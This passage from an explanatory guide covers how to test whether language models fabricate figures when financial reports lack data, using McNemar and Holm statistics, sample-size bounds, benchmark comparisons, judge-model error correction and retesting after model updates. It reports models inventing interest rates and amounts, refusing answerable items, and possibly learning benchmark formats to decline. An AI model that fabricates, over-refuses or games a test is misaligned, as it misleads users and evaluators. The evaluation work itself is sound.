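Testing both instructions on the same items lets the analyst compare them item by item. Suppose the model fabricates on 10 items under both instructions, on 20 only under A and on 2 only under B. The 10 shared failures don't help show which instruction is better. If the two were equally good, each of the other 22 failures would be equally likely to occur under A alone or B alone.

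This is the exact McNemar test, which *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* sets out. With *n* items that differ and *m* on the smaller side, the two-sided result is

*p* = 2 × (the sum of C(*n*, *k*) for *k* from 0 to *m*) / 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Here that gives 2 × (1 + 22 + 231) / 4,194,304, or about 0.0001. Chance would very rarely produce a split this uneven.

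The false refusals need the same test. If 13 answerable items are refused only under B and 2 only under A, *p* is about 0.007, so B's extra refusals are probably real too.

An analyst who tries many instructions will eventually find a difference by luck. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest *p* by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, with no corrected value allowed to be lower than the one before it. In Nandula's results, giving Granite-4.2-8B a second try after a failed check added 8 wrong answers that passed the checks and removed none. Correcting for 23 comparisons raised the *p* for this difference from 0.008 to 0.058, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

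Repeatedly adjusting the wording to fix failed items may produce an instruction that works only on those items. It is safer to adjust the wording using half of the questions and measure the rates on the other half.

### How many questions are enough

A clean result on a small test is weak evidence. If a model fabricates on none of *n* independent items, the highest true rate still compatible with that result, at one-sided 95% confidence, is

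1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

according to *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which derives the formula for adverse events in medical trials.

| Missing-data items, with no fabrications | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

JurisTech's May test had only 15 finance questions, so even with no fabrications, the model's true fabrication rate could still have been 18%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 questions with no fabrications, or about 470 with one.

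Only items with missing data count toward these totals. If 5% of real requests lack data, an analyst would need to collect about 6,000 requests to find 300 such items, so deliberately removing figures is much quicker.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Questions about the same report are not, because an unusual layout could cause the same mistake in many of them, so three questions from each of 100 reports are better evidence than 30 from each of 10.

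### The most accurate model and the least inventive one

Published benchmarks can help an analyst choose which models to test, but their headline rates depend heavily on definitions. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) used Financial Touchstone, one of the benchmarks closest to an analyst's work, to test 20 models on 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports. The questions covered revenue, growth, cash flows, key financial figures, business segments and legal form.

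Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, at 88.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest hallucination rate but ranked thirteenth in accuracy. The table shows some of the models in order of accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.5% | 0.13% |
| Mistral 3 | 81.3% | 13.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 80.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.6% | 0.08% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 4.5% |

An analyst who compared Kimi K2.6 and Mistral 3 on accuracy alone would see a gap of about two points and miss that Mistral 3's hallucination rate is a hundred times as high.

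Spörer counts a claim as a hallucination only when the source doesn't support it. A real number taken from the wrong row or year counts as an error but not as a hallucination, so Gemini's 0.08% hallucination rate doesn't mean that nearly all its figures were right. Nandula's checks often missed real numbers taken from the wrong place.

The headline rates also leave out the 575 questions for which the search program failed to find enough of the report. Those questions come closest to testing what a model does when a report is missing a line. With them included, Gemini's rate rises to 0.17% and Kimi's stays at 0.13%, which reverses their order. The percentages are consistent with 2 hallucinated answers for Gemini and 3 for Kimi without these questions, and 5 and 4 with them, so the models differ by only one answer either way, too few to show which is better.

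Changing a benchmark's questions and grading can affect scores more than changing the model. *AI understands Finance but is often blind when searching for Information* (University of St. Gallen, 2025) reported 91.6% accuracy and 3.2% hallucination for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the earlier version of the benchmark. Spörer then reworded all six question types, corrected some reference answers and tightened the grading rules, including those that separate errors from hallucinations. The new figures are 76.6% accuracy and 0.08% hallucination. The fall in hallucination isn't evidence that the model improved, though it isn't possible to tell how much each change contributed.

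Spörer also used the failed searches to check whether the models had memorised the answers. Across all models, accuracy was 77.9% when the retrieved passages were sufficient and 12.0% when they were not. If the models had memorised the answers, accuracy should have fallen much less. The 12.0% doesn't prove that they remembered anything, because those correct answers may have come from partial evidence.

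### Second in one ranking, last in another

MiMo V2.5 Pro came last of eight models in the May test reported in JurisTech's *2026 LLM Hallucination Benchmark Research Note* (2026). According to the same note, it had the second-lowest hallucination rate on *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In an April 2026 copy of that benchmark's leaderboard, it is third, with a hallucination rate of 25%, behind two versions of Grok 4.20, or second if those two count as one model.

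*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of memory. Models answer 6,000 difficult factual questions without documents or tools, and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. JurisTech's test instead measures whether a model detects that a question has no valid answer.

| | AA-Omniscience | JurisTech's May test |
|---|---|---|
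| What the model must do | Recall a fact, or admit that it can't | Notice that information is missing or that every option is wrong |
| Answer format | A short answer in the model's own words | Multiple choice |
| Explicit permission to decline | Yes | No |
| Questions | 6,000 | 30 unanswerable, 15 answerable |
| Supplied documents | None | None |

A model can admit that it doesn't know a fact and still invent figures to complete a calculation. MiMo could admit that it didn't know an obscure date, but in JurisTech's test it made up interest rates and investment amounts and treated them as given.

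JurisTech suggests another explanation for the rankings. Some of the AA-Omniscience questions are public, so a model could learn to recognise the format and decline to answer. That is possible, but there is no direct evidence for it, and Jackson and colleagues released only 10% of the questions. Rewriting the private questions in a different format would test this. The difference between the tasks is enough to explain the rankings without it.

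The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience also has an unusual denominator:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model got wrong or declined, so it leaves out correct answers. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If the first gets 20 right and declines 60, its rate is 20 / 80, or 25%. If the second gets 60 right and declines 20, its rate is 20 / 40, or 50%. The second model is more useful and gives no more wrong answers, but its hallucination rate is twice as high.

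A model can also have a very low rate because it knows little and declines to answer when unsure. In a June 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably knows few of the answers and declines almost all the other questions.

AA-Omniscience has a separate index that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. A model that declined every question would still have scored zero on it and ranked fourth of the 36 models in the original test.

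Neither test supplies a document, so neither measures how well a model keeps to one. An analyst can use them to draw up a shortlist, but should choose from it by testing the models on the firm's own reports.

### Errors in the grading

A judge model can make grading faster, but its mistakes distort the measured fabrication rate. Suppose it catches 90% of fabrications and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers. If the true fabrication rate is 30%, it will flag 30.5% of answers, which is close to the true rate. If the true rate is 1%, it will flag about 5.9%, most of them wrongly. A judge can therefore greatly overstate how often a good model fabricates, even if its estimate for a poor model was accurate.

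Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction. Applied to fabrications, it is

corrected rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where sensitivity is the judge's recall for fabrications and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. In the example, (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) gives back the true 1%.

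To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to grade a sample of the same answers. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a less accurate judge, narrowing the confidence interval to ten percentage points takes about 200 human grades. The sample should include answers from both instructions, because a cautious instruction produces more hedged wording, and a judge that misclassifies hedging as fabrication would penalise B unfairly.

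A test of 200 items is often simpler to grade without a judge model. A program can check the answers to answerable items against the key, and a person can read the answers to the missing-data items without knowing which instruction produced them.

A judge model can also give different verdicts on the same input. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini reversed its verdict in 2.8% of repeated trials and GPT-4.1-mini in 7.9%. This happened even at a temperature of zero, which should make a model always choose its most probable word.

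### Repeated runs

The tested model's output can also vary between runs. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested five models on financial tasks at a temperature of zero. Two small models gave identical output every time, but GPT-OSS-120B was consistent in only 12.5% of cases. The published confidence interval of 3.5% to 36% suggests about 16 runs, so the exact figure is very uncertain.

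*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated each test of AI agents ten times and concluded that a gain of three percentage points on a single run could be due to chance alone. An analyst should therefore run the whole test several times under each instruction and report the spread as well as the average.

Repeating the runs also helps find intermittent failures. If a model fabricates on an item one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and five runs have a 33% chance. Five runs of 100 items do not count as 500 independent items, because the repeats improve the estimate for those 100 questions but give no information about other reports.

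### Retesting after a change

A passing result applies only to the arrangement the analyst tested. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of test items and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompt, the retrieval method or a large part of the document collection changes.

Suppliers don't always announce changes to their models. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The study suggests that the service had changed without notice, although random variation could also explain a single failure. Spörer had a similar problem with DeepSeek. Two runs meant to test different versions used the same undated model name, and their answers differed on 1,527 of 2,967 questions. The supplier's records could not confirm which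 version had answered. A firm should use a dated model version where the supplier offers one, save the name and settings with the results, and rerun the test regularly, even if nothing seems to have changed.

Comparing overall rates can miss a change. Suppose B produces 12 fabrications on the 100 missing-data items both before and after an update, but 8 of the old ones have disappeared and 8 are new. The rate is the same and the McNemar test gives a *p* of 1, although 16 items now have a different outcome. *RADE* (2026) recommends directly measuring the share of items whose outcome changed and inspecting those items. If all 8 new fabrications concern leases, the firm can stop using the model for lease questions or return to the old version.

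This measure doesn't detect an answer that changes from one number to another, so the analyst still has to compare the figures with the answer key. The test also needs new questions alongside the fixed ones. Developers may eventually train on a test that becomes public, and a firm that keeps adjusting its instruction to pass the same 200 questions will learn less from them each time.
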